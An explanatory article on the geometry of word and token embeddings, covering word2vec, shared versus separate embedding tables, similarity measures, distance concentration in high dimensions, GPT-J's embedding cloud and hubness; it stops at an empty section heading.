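# The geometry of word-embedding spaces and the behaviour of distance in high dimensions

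## Word vectors and the ways to measure distance between them

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer program. The list, called a vector, gives the coordinates of a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Words that people use in similar ways tend to be near each other in this space. Every modern language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, begins by turning its input into such vectors. According to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*, Meta's Llama 3 uses 4,096 numbers for each word and OpenAI's GPT-3 uses 12,288.

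People measure distances between word vectors to find synonyms, search documents by meaning and sort texts by topic. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, most distances are nearly equal, and a few points, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of a great many others. The strength of both effects depends on which vectors and which distance measure one uses, and there are several options for each.

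### Word2vec

Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Word vectors are based on this idea, which is older than today's language models. Word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, turns it into a prediction task. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes the program's skip-gram version, which moves through a text one word at a time and learns to predict the words on either side.

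Each word has two vectors, an input vector used when it is the centre word and an output vector used when it is a candidate neighbour. To score a candidate, the program takes the dot product of the centre word's input vector and the candidate's output vector, which means multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for the whole vocabulary. In a three-word vocabulary, scores of 5, 3 and 0 become probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%.

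With a vocabulary of 692,000 words, as in the Google experiments, that total is slow to compute. Mikolov and colleagues therefore avoid it with negative sampling, which raises the dot product with the word that occurred nearby and lowers the dot products with a few words drawn at random (5 to 20 for small training sets, 2 to 5 for large ones). Words that appear in similar contexts receive similar updates, so their vectors move closer together. The result is a static word embedding, one fixed vector per word, so "bank" has the same coordinates whether it refers to a riverbank or a financial institution. GloVe, a later method from Stanford, also produces static embeddings, by fitting dot products to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts.

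Mikolov and colleagues' training objective contains no distance measure. They used cosine similarity, which compares vectors by the angle between them, only when they tested the trained vectors on analogies. For example, they subtracted the vector for "Germany" from the vector for "Berlin", added the vector for "France", and checked whether the closest word to the result was "Paris".

### One token's path through a language model

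To continue the text "The cat sat on the", a language model first needs a tokeniser to cut it into tokens, the words, word pieces or character strings that the model treats as single units. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives 30,000 to 130,000 tokens as the usual size of the vocabulary. Each token has a number that identifies its row in a large table, the embedding matrix. That row is the token embedding. Mathematicians often write the lookup as multiplying the matrix by a vector with a 1 in the token's place and zeros everywhere else, which gives the same row.

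The vector then passes through the model's layers, several dozen of them in a large model. Each layer computes something from this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result to this vector. The sum after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. The word "bank" starts with the same coordinates whether it follows "river" or "savings", but its coordinates differ between the two contexts after the first few layers.

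To predict the next token, the model takes the final hidden state at the last position, here that of the second "the", and compares it with a second table that also has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. These are the unembedding vectors. The comparison is a dot product followed by a softmax, just as in word2vec. Writing h for the final hidden state and uᵢ for the unembedding vector of token i,

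probability of token i = exp(uᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h).

Training adjusts the numbers in both tables and in all the layers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

A sentence embedding is a single vector that a model, usually one trained specially for the purpose, outputs for a whole sentence or passage. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on grading students' answers automatically, cautions that cosine similarity between such vectors measures similarity of meaning only if the model's training used cosine similarity. In that case, people compare the vectors with the same measure that shaped them, an advantage that token embeddings and unembedding vectors lack.

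### One table or two

Both tables have a row for every token, and a designer can save memory by using a single table for both jobs. Press and Wolf (2016) argued for this in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*. In one of their models, sharing the table cut the parameters from 66 million to 51 million and improved prediction.

The same trick makes word2vec worse. When Press and Wolf merged its input and output vectors, the correlation between its similarities and people's on MEN, a benchmark of human similarity judgements, fell from 0.66 to 0.50. Words seldom occur next to themselves, so word2vec is trained to give each word a low score as its own neighbour. With one shared vector, that score is the vector's dot product with itself, or its squared length, so only shrinking the vector can lower it. A language model avoids this problem because its layers transform the input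 vector before the final score is computed.

Smaller models now tend to use one table for both input and output embeddings, while larger models tend to keep two. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters as sharing one table, and Llama 3, OLMo 2 and 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models as keeping two. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) adds Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 to the models that share one.

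Any statement about a model's "embeddings" depends on whether the model uses one table for both input and output or a separate table for each. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo, one with a shared table and one with separate tables. In the run with separate tables, a token's embedding and its unembedding vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.012, so they were almost at right angles. The best linear map from one table to the other raised this only to 0.574. The shared table resembled the separate output table (0.719 after a linear map) more than the separate input table (0.525). Measurements on the token embeddings of GPT-2 or Gemma therefore largely describe unembedding vectors, and may not carry over to Llama 3's input table.

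### Dot product, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance

For two vectors a and b, the dot product a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It equals the length of a times the length of b times the cosine of the angle between them. Cosine similarity is that last factor alone: the dot product divided by both lengths, running from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. A single identity connects all three:

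‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 (a · b),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. If every vector has length 1, the right-hand side becomes 2 − 2 cos θ, with θ the angle between the two, and all three measures put neighbours in the same order. Once lengths vary, they can disagree completely. Take the query (3, 0) and three candidates in the plane:

| Candidate | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
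|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 10) | 30 | 0.71 | 12.2 |
| B = (1, 0) | 3 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| C = (3, 1) | 9 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

A ranks first by dot product because it is long, B by cosine because it points in exactly the same direction, and C by distance because it is closest. C is at distance zero from itself, but its dot product with itself is 10 and with A is 40, so C is not its own best match by dot product. *Timestamped Embedding-Matching Acoustic-to-Word CTC ASR* (2023) points out that a vector is sure to be its own best match under the dot product only when all vectors have the same length.

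A Google guide for developers warns that items appearing often in training tend to get long vectors, and it recommends the dot product for people who want popularity to count.

### Layer normalisation and the argument for directions

Most models normalise a token's vector before a layer uses it. The original transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates from each one, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Llama and many later models use RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed as a substitute that needs less computation. It skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

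The vector (2, 4, 4, 8) has a root mean square of 5, so RMSNorm turns it into (0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.6), which has length 2. It gives the same output for (4, 8, 8, 16). In general, the output has length √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions every normalized vector has length 64. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that these vectors all lie on one sphere, or on an ellipsoid once the gains have stretched it.

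Some researchers conclude that it is misleading to picture tokens as points with distances between them, and better to picture them as directions on a sphere, each with a length attached. Because of normalisation, no layer receives the length of a hidden state, and the final step scores tokens by their dot product with that state rather than their distance from it. By the identity above, ranking tokens by their distance to a fixed h differs from ranking them by their dot product with h only because of the term ‖uᵢ‖², the squared length of each unembedding vector. If those lengths were all equal, the nearest token would also be the most probable one.

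The argument is right about scoring, but length still affects the model. In the usual arrangement, which *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls pre-layer-normalisation, the model normalises only the copy of the hidden state that goes into each layer's computation, then adds the layer's output to the unnormalised hidden state. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a hidden state of length 1 by 45 degrees and one of length 10 by less than 6, so a token that starts out with a long embedding is harder to redirect. The unembedding vectors are usually not normalised either, so doubling the length of one doubles that token's score in every context, whether that score is positive or negative.

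### How much training says about distance

Because only the scores matter to training, different sets of vectors can do equally well. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models give the same scores on all inputs, then under mild conditions their final hidden states differ by an invertible linear map, which may stretch some directions and squeeze others. For example, in a model with separate embedding and unembedding tables, one can double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve the first gain of the last normalisation (and the first bias, if there is one). This changes the distances and angles between unembedding vectors but leaves every dot product, and so every prediction, the same. Lee and Kondor also note that adding one fixed vector to all the unembedding vectors leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. That shift preserves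 the distances between the vectors but alters their cosines.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems, which learn vectors for users and items. Under one common training objective, a fitted model's vectors can be rescaled in many ways without affecting the fit, and one rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of exactly zero. Another objective penalises the size of each learned matrix separately, much as weight decay does in deep learning. Its solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change cosines or distances. Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but did not test this. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) finds the same freedom in static word embeddings, where equally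 good solutions can get different scores on tests that use cosine similarity.

Distances in a trained model can still be meaningful. Wang (2026) proves in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that, under a softmax, the distance between two tokens' vectors in the output table tracks how much the tokens' contexts differ, within an error of √(ε/p), where ε is the model's average prediction error and p is the probability of the rarer token. In a small simulation with 16 groups of related tokens, the rank correlation between vector distance and context difference was 0.79. But the guarantee is weak for most of a real vocabulary, because it gives no information whenever ε exceeds p, and the average token probability in a vocabulary of 100,000 is 0.00001. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) note in *Large Language Models* that nothing in training ensures that synonyms lie close together,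 and that one synonym may be a single token while the other takes several, which leaves no pair of vectors to compare.

Another reply is that training produces one particular set of numbers, and the distances computed from them are facts about the model people actually use. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, accept this but hold that any broader claim requires showing the same geometry across several training runs. The reply seems sufficient for someone who only needs to search or perturb one given model.

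Several common operations use these distances. Search returns the stored vectors nearest to a query, and clustering groups vectors that lie close together. Engineers who optimise an input vector without restricting it to real tokens often add a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest token embedding. To convert the vector back to text, they may use nearest-token rounding, which replaces it with the closest token embedding. Others add random noise to embeddings, for privacy or to make training more robust, and must choose how far to move each vector. Search, clustering and rounding need only the order of the distances, which stays the same if all the vectors double in length. Penalties and noise levels depend on the size of the distances, so a setting that suits one model can be far too strong or too weak for another.

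## Why distances in high dimensions are nearly equal

Search and nearest-token rounding work only if some vectors are noticeably closer than others. Distances between random points in a room differ noticeably, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions, random points are almost all the same distance apart. This effect, called distance concentration, arises because Euclidean distance adds up squared differences across all the coordinates. It affects some sets of vectors much more than others.

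### Adding up many small differences

Suppose two points in d dimensions have coordinates drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference between the points in any one coordinate also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. The squared distance between the points is the sum of d such squares. Because the squares are independent, their variances add as well as their means, so the squared distance has mean 2d and variance 8d.

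The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, √(8d), which grows much more slowly than the mean because high and low terms partly cancel. Dividing one by the other gives the relative spread of the squared distance, √(2/d). Taking a square root halves small percentage differences (a number 2% above average has a root about 1% above average), so

relative spread of the distance ≈ 1/√(2d).

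If each coordinate is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the distance between two random points averages 2.3 in 3 dimensions, with a standard deviation 42% as large as that average. In 300 dimensions the average is 24.5 and the standard deviation is only 4% of it. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) plotted 10,000 such distances for each case in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*. In 300 dimensions, none was below 20 and most were around 25.

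The absolute spread of the distances hardly changes with the dimension. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, simulated 100 random points in each of several dimensions and measured the distances between them. The last column here is the standard deviation divided by the average distance.

| Dimensions | Average distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
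| 1 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 81% |
| 10 | 4.41 | 1.05 | 24% |
| 100 | 14.05 | 0.96 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 44.65 | 0.94 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 141.50 | 0.98 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 447.35 | 1.04 | 0.2% |

Every point still has a nearest neighbour. Among 100,000 random points in 300 dimensions, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 21 away and its farthest is about 28 away. But many other points are almost as near as the nearest, and Nielsen and colleagues note that a little noise is likely to change which one is nearest.

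### Thin shells and right angles

The same sum gives the length of a random vector, which is its distance from the origin. The squared length is a sum of d squares that each have mean 1 and variance 2, so it averages d, and the length is close to √d. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.7 in any large dimension, so almost all the points lie in a thin shell with radius √d. When Wegner drew 50,000 random points in 100 dimensions, their lengths clustered around 10.

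In high dimensions, hardly any points land near the origin, even though the cloud is densest there, because the region has so little volume. Shrinking a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by 0.99 once for each dimension, which leaves 97% of the volume in 3 dimensions, 5% in 300, and about one part in 10¹⁸ in 4,096.

The same argument works for distances from any fixed point a. The squared distance from a to a random point averages d + ‖a‖², and its relative spread is no larger than when measured from the origin. The cloud therefore looks like a thin shell from any point, with a radius that grows with that point's distance from the origin.

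Random vectors are also nearly perpendicular. Their dot product is a sum of d products and has mean 0 and variance d, so its size is typically about √d. The two lengths multiply to about d, so the cosine similarity is typically about 1/√d in size. In 300 dimensions that is 0.058, which corresponds to an angle about 3 degrees from a right angle. In 4,096 dimensions it is 0.016, or about 1 degree from a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, two nearly perpendicular vectors with lengths of about √d are about √(2d) apart, which matches the distance found above.

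A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular, and the number of these grows exponentially with the dimension. A language model can therefore keep tens of thousands of token embeddings nearly perpendicular to each other.

Not every model's token embeddings are nearly at right angles to each other. Guha computed the cosine similarities between all token embeddings in dozens of open models and used the mean plus two standard deviations to measure how far each model departs from right angles. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would score 0.03. One class of models, generally those with more dimensions, scored below 0.1, and their similarities clustered tightly around zero. The other class scored above 0.2, with average similarities mostly between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the models in the second class use the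 same table for input and output, but a few don't, and a few models in the first class do.

### Conditions for concentration

Training does not produce independent random coordinates, so the derivation above does not apply directly to word vectors. *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) gives a much more general condition. Take the distance from a query to a random data point, or a fixed power of it such as its square, and divide its variance by the square of its mean. If this relative variance goes to zero as the dimension grows, the farthest point becomes hardly any farther away than the nearest. That is, for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest distance is at most (1 + ε) times the nearest goes to 1. For the Gaussian cloud, the relative variance of the squared distance is 2/d, which goes to zero.

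The proof first shows that if the relative variance vanishes, each distance divided by its average converges to 1. Because the number of data points stays fixed as the dimension grows, the smallest and largest of these ratios also converge to 1, and so does the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest.

The result assumes a fixed number of points. Beyer and colleagues give the example of points drawn from the corners of a cube, where the contrast between near and far points returns once there are nearly as many points as corners. A cube in 300 dimensions has 2³⁰⁰ corners, far more than the number of tokens in any vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has only about 2¹⁷.

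Coordinates can depend on each other and still meet the condition. In one of their simulations, each coordinate was half the previous one plus a new random number, drawn from a range that grew with each coordinate. The distances among a million points behaved almost exactly as they did for independent coordinates. With independent coordinates, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest in one dimension, but only 4 times as far in 20 dimensions.

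The condition also holds for a cloud that is 1/√i as wide in its i-th direction as in its first, but convergence is slow. By the same calculation as before, distances in such a cloud still vary by about 10% in 4,096 dimensions, as much as in a round cloud with only 48. The extreme case is a cloud with no width in most directions. When Beyer and colleagues placed points on a flat plane inside spaces of up to 100 dimensions, the contrast between near and far stayed the same as in two dimensions. The contrast depends on the number of directions in which the points really vary, known as the intrinsic dimension.

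The 1999 theorem left open whether distances can also concentrate when their relative variance does not go to zero. Durrant and Kabán (2009) proved in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful* that they cannot, provided the sample is large enough for the average distance to fall between the smallest and the largest. Together, the two results show that under that condition distances concentrate if and only if their relative variance goes to zero.

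They applied it to data in which a few hidden factors influence many coordinates at once. Suppose every coordinate of a point is the sum of one shared number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and its own independent noise with variance 1. The relative variance of the squared length then approaches 0.26 as coordinates are added, whereas for 1,000 independent normal coordinates it would be 0.002. The lengths stay spread out because the shared number's effect adds up over the coordinates instead of cancelling. If only a small share of the coordinates depends on any factor, and that share shrinks as coordinates are added, the noise in the rest dominates and distances concentrate.

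How nearly equal distances are varies a great deal between real data sets. Durrant and Kabán looked at 25 adenocarcinoma samples, each with 9,857 gene-activity measurements. For every sample, half of the others were within 1.3 times the distance to its nearest neighbour. Distances between text documents, represented by thousands of word counts, were much more spread out. Durrant and Kabán suggest that this is one reason why automatic classification has worked well on text and poorly on some gene data. Their comparison covers only seven data sets, and word counts differ from trained embeddings, so it gives no direct estimate for a language model. Nielsen and colleagues, who compared vectors inside language models, were surprised to find that distances did not concentrate in every case.

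### Clusters

Concentration also fails when the data fall into well-separated clusters and the query lies inside one of them. Suppose two round Gaussian clusters in 300 dimensions have unit variance in each coordinate and centres 20 apart. Two points in the same cluster are about √600 = 24.5 apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. Two points in different clusters are about √(600 + 400) = 31.6 apart, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. These ranges hardly overlap, so distance reliably shows which cluster a point belongs to, even though points in the same cluster are typically farther apart than the two centres.

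The ratio between the two distances is only 1.3 here, so a ratio close to 1 does not prove that the order of the distances is meaningless. The order is meaningful if the gap between related and unrelated points is large compared with the random spread, and in high dimensions that spread is small too.

Beyer and colleagues note two limits to this exception. The points in the right cluster are still at nearly equal distances from the query, so the single nearest point means little and the sensible answer is the whole cluster. If the query lies outside all the clusters, choosing the nearest cluster has the same problem as choosing the nearest point.

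Token embeddings seem to have some of this structure. In the class of models whose cosine similarities cluster around zero, Guha found a tail of pairs with much higher similarities. Much of the tail comes from groups such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", whose members lie closer to each other than to other tokens. The great majority of pairs are unrelated and have nearly equal distances, but a search for neighbours depends on the small minority in the tail.

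### Other distance formulas

If the trouble comes from adding up squares, another formula might avoid it. Euclidean distance is the p = 2 case of a family of distances that raise each absolute coordinate difference to a power p, add the results and take the p-th root. With p = 1, the formula adds the absolute differences, which gives the Manhattan distance, named after the length of a walk along a street grid.

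Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, compared these formulas on points spread evenly through a cube. Their measure was the relative contrast, the gap between the farthest and nearest distance divided by the nearest. For two points, it shrinks in proportion to

√(1/(2p + 1)) / √d.

Every distance in the family therefore loses contrast at the same rate, 1/√d, but contrast is higher for smaller p. In a simulation with sets of 10 random points in 20 dimensions, Manhattan distance had more contrast than Euclidean distance in 97.1% of 1,000 trials. The same paper recommended values of p below 1, which it called fractional distances, and reported that they improved a standard clustering method.

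The formula also shows that the gain is limited. Manhattan distance in 300 dimensions has the same contrast as Euclidean distance in 180. Even as p approaches zero, the contrast in 300 dimensions rises only to that of Euclidean distance in 60, where distances are still tightly bunched.

Higher contrast also does not guarantee better results. Mirkes and Allohibi (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality*, confirmed that fractional distances have more contrast than Euclidean distance, but found that this advantage fades as the dimension grows. In nearest-neighbour classification, higher contrast did not improve accuracy, and the least accurate distance formula differed between databases.

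Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, then settled most of the theoretical question. For a broad class of data with independent coordinates, including the evenly spread points of the 2001 paper, the probability that a vector's length differs from its typical value by more than a given percentage falls exponentially with the dimension. The same bound holds for every p. The exceptions are data whose coordinates are often at or very near zero. With a tiny p, the sum then roughly counts the nonzero coordinates, and the p-th root turns small differences in that count into enormous differences in length. The lengths therefore have plenty of contrast, but much of it reflects only how many zeros a vector contains.

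### GPT-J's token embeddings

GPT-J, an open language model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, has 50,257 token embeddings with 4,096 coordinates each. In a post on the forum LessWrong, mwatkins (2023), in *Mapping the semantic void*, reported where they lie:

| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Typical length of a token embedding | about 2 |
| Distance from the origin to the centroid | 1.718 |
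| Average distance from a token to the centroid | 1.003 |
| Average distance between two tokens | 1.419 |
| Smallest and largest distance in 10 million random pairs | 0.043 and 1.752 |

A single cloud centred away from the origin explains the averages. The path from the origin to a token consists of a step of 1.718 to the centroid and a step of 1.003 from there to the token. In high dimensions these two steps are almost always nearly perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem gives a distance from the origin of √(1.718² + 1.003²) = 1.99. Two tokens both lie 1.003 from the centroid, again in nearly perpendicular directions, so the distance between them should be 1.003 × √2 = 1.418.

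This agreement alone is weak evidence for a Gaussian shape. In any cloud of points, the average squared length equals the squared length of the centroid plus the average squared distance to the centroid, because the other terms cancel in the average. The average squared distance between two points is also always twice the average squared distance to the centroid. In high dimensions, these relations hold for almost every individual token and pair as well as on average, as the narrow histograms in the post show.

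The post first interpreted the measurements differently. The tokens' lengths put them in a thin shell of radius 2 around the origin, and their distances to the centroid put them in a second shell of radius 1 around the centroid. The post concluded that the tokens occupy the region where the two shells intersect, and illustrated this with a three-dimensional model in which that region looked like a ring. It also suggested that some kind of repulsion between tokens might explain why the distances between them varied so little.

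A commenter, leogao, answered with a simulation. It drew 10,000 points from one Gaussian cloud in 1,000 dimensions and added 3 to every coordinate, which put the centre 94.9 from the origin. The lengths fell in a thin shell at 100, which is √(94.9² + 1,000), and the distances to the centroid formed a much smaller shell. The histograms showed two shells even though the data was a single cloud. Another commenter, Carl Feynman, pointed out that the same would happen around any reference point. Nearly all the tokens would be about √(25 + 1) = 5.1 away from a point that is 5 from GPT-J's centroid in a random direction. mwatkins accepted the correction and added a note to the post. The tokens do lie where the two shells meet, but they also lie in countless other shells, and repulsion is not needed to explain the narrow range of distances.

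The position of the centroid is one of two features of the measurements that a round random cloud would not produce. If 50,257 random vectors of this size were centred on the origin, their average would be less than 0.01 from it, so chance in sampling cannot explain the measured distance of 1.718. A third commenter, Dmitry Vaintrob, pointed this out at the time. Because the centroid is so far from the origin, GPT-J's token embeddings are far from perpendicular when angles are measured from the origin, as in cosine similarity. The average cosine similarity between two tokens is about 0.75, an angle of about 42 degrees. The right angles appear only after the centroid is subtracted from every vector.

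Distances from the centroid in GPT-J are concentrated, but more loosely than the number of coordinates would suggest. In a round Gaussian cloud with 4,096 dimensions and a radius of 1, practically every point would be between 0.95 and 1.05 from the centre. In GPT-J, about 500 tokens are more than 1.1 from the centroid and about 1,000 are less than 0.9 from it, with the closest at only 0.06. The vectors may vary much more in some directions than in others, or some tokens may belong to a different population from the rest. The smallest pairwise distance fits the second explanation, because any two tokens close to the centroid must also be close to each other.

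## Why a few points become the nearest neighbour of many others

When distances are nearly equal, small differences decide which point is nearest. In most high-dimensional data these differences are systematic, so a few points are the nearest neighbours of a great many others, while many points are nobody's nearest neighbour. Researchers call this pattern hubness. It arises mainly because some points lie a little closer to the centre of the data than the rest, which puts them a little closer to almost every other point.

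### Counting neighbours

The k-occurrence of a point is the number of other points that have it among their k nearest neighbours. Here are the counts for five points in the plane, with k = 1:

| Point | Its nearest neighbour | Distance | Its 1-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| O = (0, 0) | A | 4 | 4 |
| A = (4, 0) | O | 4 | 1 |
| B = (0, 5) | O | 5 | 0 |
| C = (−6, 0) | O | 6 | 0 |
| D = (0, −7) | O | 7 | 0 |

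O is the nearest neighbour of all four other points. It is a hub, a point with a k-occurrence far above the average. B, C and D are antihubs, points with a k-occurrence at or near zero.

Being a nearest neighbour is not always mutual. O is D's nearest neighbour, but D is the farthest point from O. They are 7 apart, and D has no closer point, while O has three. Each point has exactly k nearest neighbours, so the average number of k-occurrences per point is always k. If a few points have very high counts, fewer are left for the other points.

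In low dimensions, geometry limits how many points can share the same nearest neighbour. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) gives the maximum as 2 on a line, 5 in the plane and 11 in three-dimensional space. This limit grows exponentially with the dimension, so very large hubs are possible in high-dimensional spaces, but whether any appear depends on how the points are distributed.

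Researchers usually measure a data set's hubness by the skewness of its k-occurrences. Skewness is the average cubed difference between each point's k-occurrence and the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A large positive value means that a few counts are far above the mean. In the example above, the differences from the mean are 3, 0, −1, −1 and −1. Their cubes average 4.8 and the standard deviation is 1.55, so the skewness is 4.8 / 1.55³ = 1.29. Counts of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 would have a skewness of zero, because the high count and the low one cancel.

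### Random points in 3, 20 and 100 dimensions

Radovanović and colleagues generated sets of 10,000 random points, drawing each coordinate independently from either the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 or the standard normal distribution. They computed each point's 5-occurrence under Euclidean distance, then the rank correlation between 5-occurrence and distance from the mean of the data. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a point closer to the mean always has a higher 5-occurrence.

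| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform | Skewness, normal | Correlation with distance from mean, uniform | Same, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.118 | −0.018 | −0.053 |
| 20 | 1.541 | 2.055 | −0.803 | −0.877 |
| 100 | 5.445 | 19.210 | −0.865 | −0.874 |

A point's count is the number of other points that have it among their five nearest neighbours. In 3 dimensions, the counts look as they would if each point's five neighbours were chosen at random. Hardly any point has a count above about 12, and a point's position doesn't affect its count. In 100 dimensions, some of the normally distributed points have counts of several hundred, and these hubs are near the mean. As the dimension rises, hubs gradually appear in the neighbour lists of more ordinary points, and a growing share of the hubs' own neighbours are also hubs.

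The result was similar for other values of k and for most other distance formulas, including fractional distances. The exception was cosine similarity, which produced hubs on the uniform points but not on the normally distributed points.

In a similar comparison in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), the skewness of the 10-occurrences of normally distributed points rose from −0.10 to 2.32 and then 11.62 as the dimension increased. When every vector was scaled to length 1, which is equivalent to using cosine similarity, the skewness was 0.05, 0.27 and 0.37.

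### The advantage of a central position

For points from a standard normal distribution, a short calculation shows where hubs come from. Suppose a search looks for the nearest neighbours of a query q, and x is one of the candidates. By the identity from the first section,

‖x − q‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖q‖² − 2 (x · q).

The query's squared length ‖q‖² is the same for all candidates, so it cannot affect their ranking. The other two terms do:

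- The candidate's squared length ‖x‖² has variance 2d, where d is the number of dimensions.
- The dot product x · q has variance ‖q‖², which is about d for a typical query. Multiplying by −2 multiplies the variance by four, so this term has variance 4d.

The two terms are uncorrelated, so the squared distance from a typical query to a random candidate has variance 2d + 4d = 6d. (The 8d in the previous section also included 2d for variation in query length.) The term that contributes 4d changes from query to query, because two random queries are nearly perpendicular and their dot products with x are nearly independent. The term that contributes 2d depends only on the candidate's length, so a candidate near the centre has the same advantage with every query. Differences in candidate length account for a third of the variance that decides the ranking.

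In 100 dimensions, a candidate two standard deviations closer to the centre than average has length 8.6 and squared length 74, compared with a squared length of 100 for an average candidate. Its squared distance to a typical query averages 174 instead of 200, so it is only about 7% closer. But with 10,000 points, a candidate must have a squared distance below about 128 to be one of the query's five nearest neighbours. The central candidate is that close to about 0.36% of typical queries and the average candidate to about 0.01%, so the central candidate is roughly 30 times as likely to be one of the five.

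The fraction of one third is the same in every dimension, so it cannot explain why there are no hubs in 3 dimensions. The difference is how close the nearest neighbours are. With 10,000 points in 3 dimensions, most queries have several points very close to them, and a point can only be that close if it has nearly the same length and direction as the query. Being near the centre therefore doesn't help a point become a neighbour of a query far from the centre. In 100 dimensions, no point is very close to the query. Its nearest neighbours are about 11 away and the average point is about 14 away, so a shorter vector can be enough to put a point among the nearest.

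For uniformly distributed points the same calculation gives one sixth instead of one third, which fits their lower skewness in 100 dimensions.

Cosine similarity is an exception because scaling every vector to length 1 puts them all on a sphere around the origin, so ‖x‖² is the same for every candidate and none has an advantage. This works only if the cloud is centred on the origin. The uniform points lay in a cube with coordinates from 0 to 1, away from the origin, so after scaling they crowded onto one side of the sphere, and those in the middle of the crowd became hubs. The exception doesn't apply to GPT-J's token embeddings either, because their centroid is far from the origin. Nielsen and colleagues prove that distance concentration does not affect the scoring step inside a language model, which compares hidden states with unembedding vectors.

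### Points at the very centre

The extreme case is a point at the centre of the cloud. In the earlier example of 100,000 normally distributed points in 300 dimensions, the centre is 17.3 from a typical point, whose nearest neighbour is about 21 away. An extra point at the centre would therefore be the nearest neighbour of almost all the others.

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) proves a version of this for cosine similarity. If all the vectors are scaled to length 1 and their centroid is then scaled to length 1 as well, the centroid is, with high probability, the nearest neighbour of almost all of them, provided that their directions vary over enough dimensions compared with the logarithm of the number of points. The effect is weaker in data that form separate clusters, where the overall centroid may not lie in any of them. The condition is easier to meet within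 a single cluster, which has fewer points.

Random sampling almost never produces a point at the centre, and the hubs in the simulations were the points on the inner side of the thin shell. They were unusual in being so close to the centre, yet they were close to a great many points. Antihubs lie on the outer side of the shell, far from all other points, and many methods for finding outliers would flag them. Deleting the hubs does not help because the next most central points then become hubs, as Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) point out in *GICDM*, a paper on measuring the quality of generated data.

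### What the main theorem proves

The main theorem of Radovanović and colleagues compares two points by their average distance to all the others in standard normal data. Neither point is farther from the centre than average, and one is closer than the other. As the dimension grows, each stays a fixed number of standard deviations from the average distance to the centre. Above some dimension, the inner point has a smaller average distance to the data than the outer one, and the difference between these averages grows with every two dimensions added.

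When one point is at the average length and another is two standard deviations closer to the centre, the gap between their average distances to other points is 0.59 in 3 dimensions and 0.96 in 100, and it approaches 1 as the dimension grows. The standard deviation of the distances from the outer point stays at roughly 0.85. The inner point's advantage therefore grows relative to the random variation in distances, even though it shrinks as a percentage of the distances.

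A point is a hub if it is among the k nearest neighbours of many queries, and its average distance to the queries does not determine whether it is. Radovanović and colleagues acknowledged this and left the formal link between their theorem and skewness for future work. Angiulli later derived a formula for a given point's k-occurrence, the number of points that have it among their k nearest neighbours, in a space with a large but finite number of dimensions (*On the Behavior of Intrinsically High-Dimensional Spaces*, 2018).

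### Fifty real data sets

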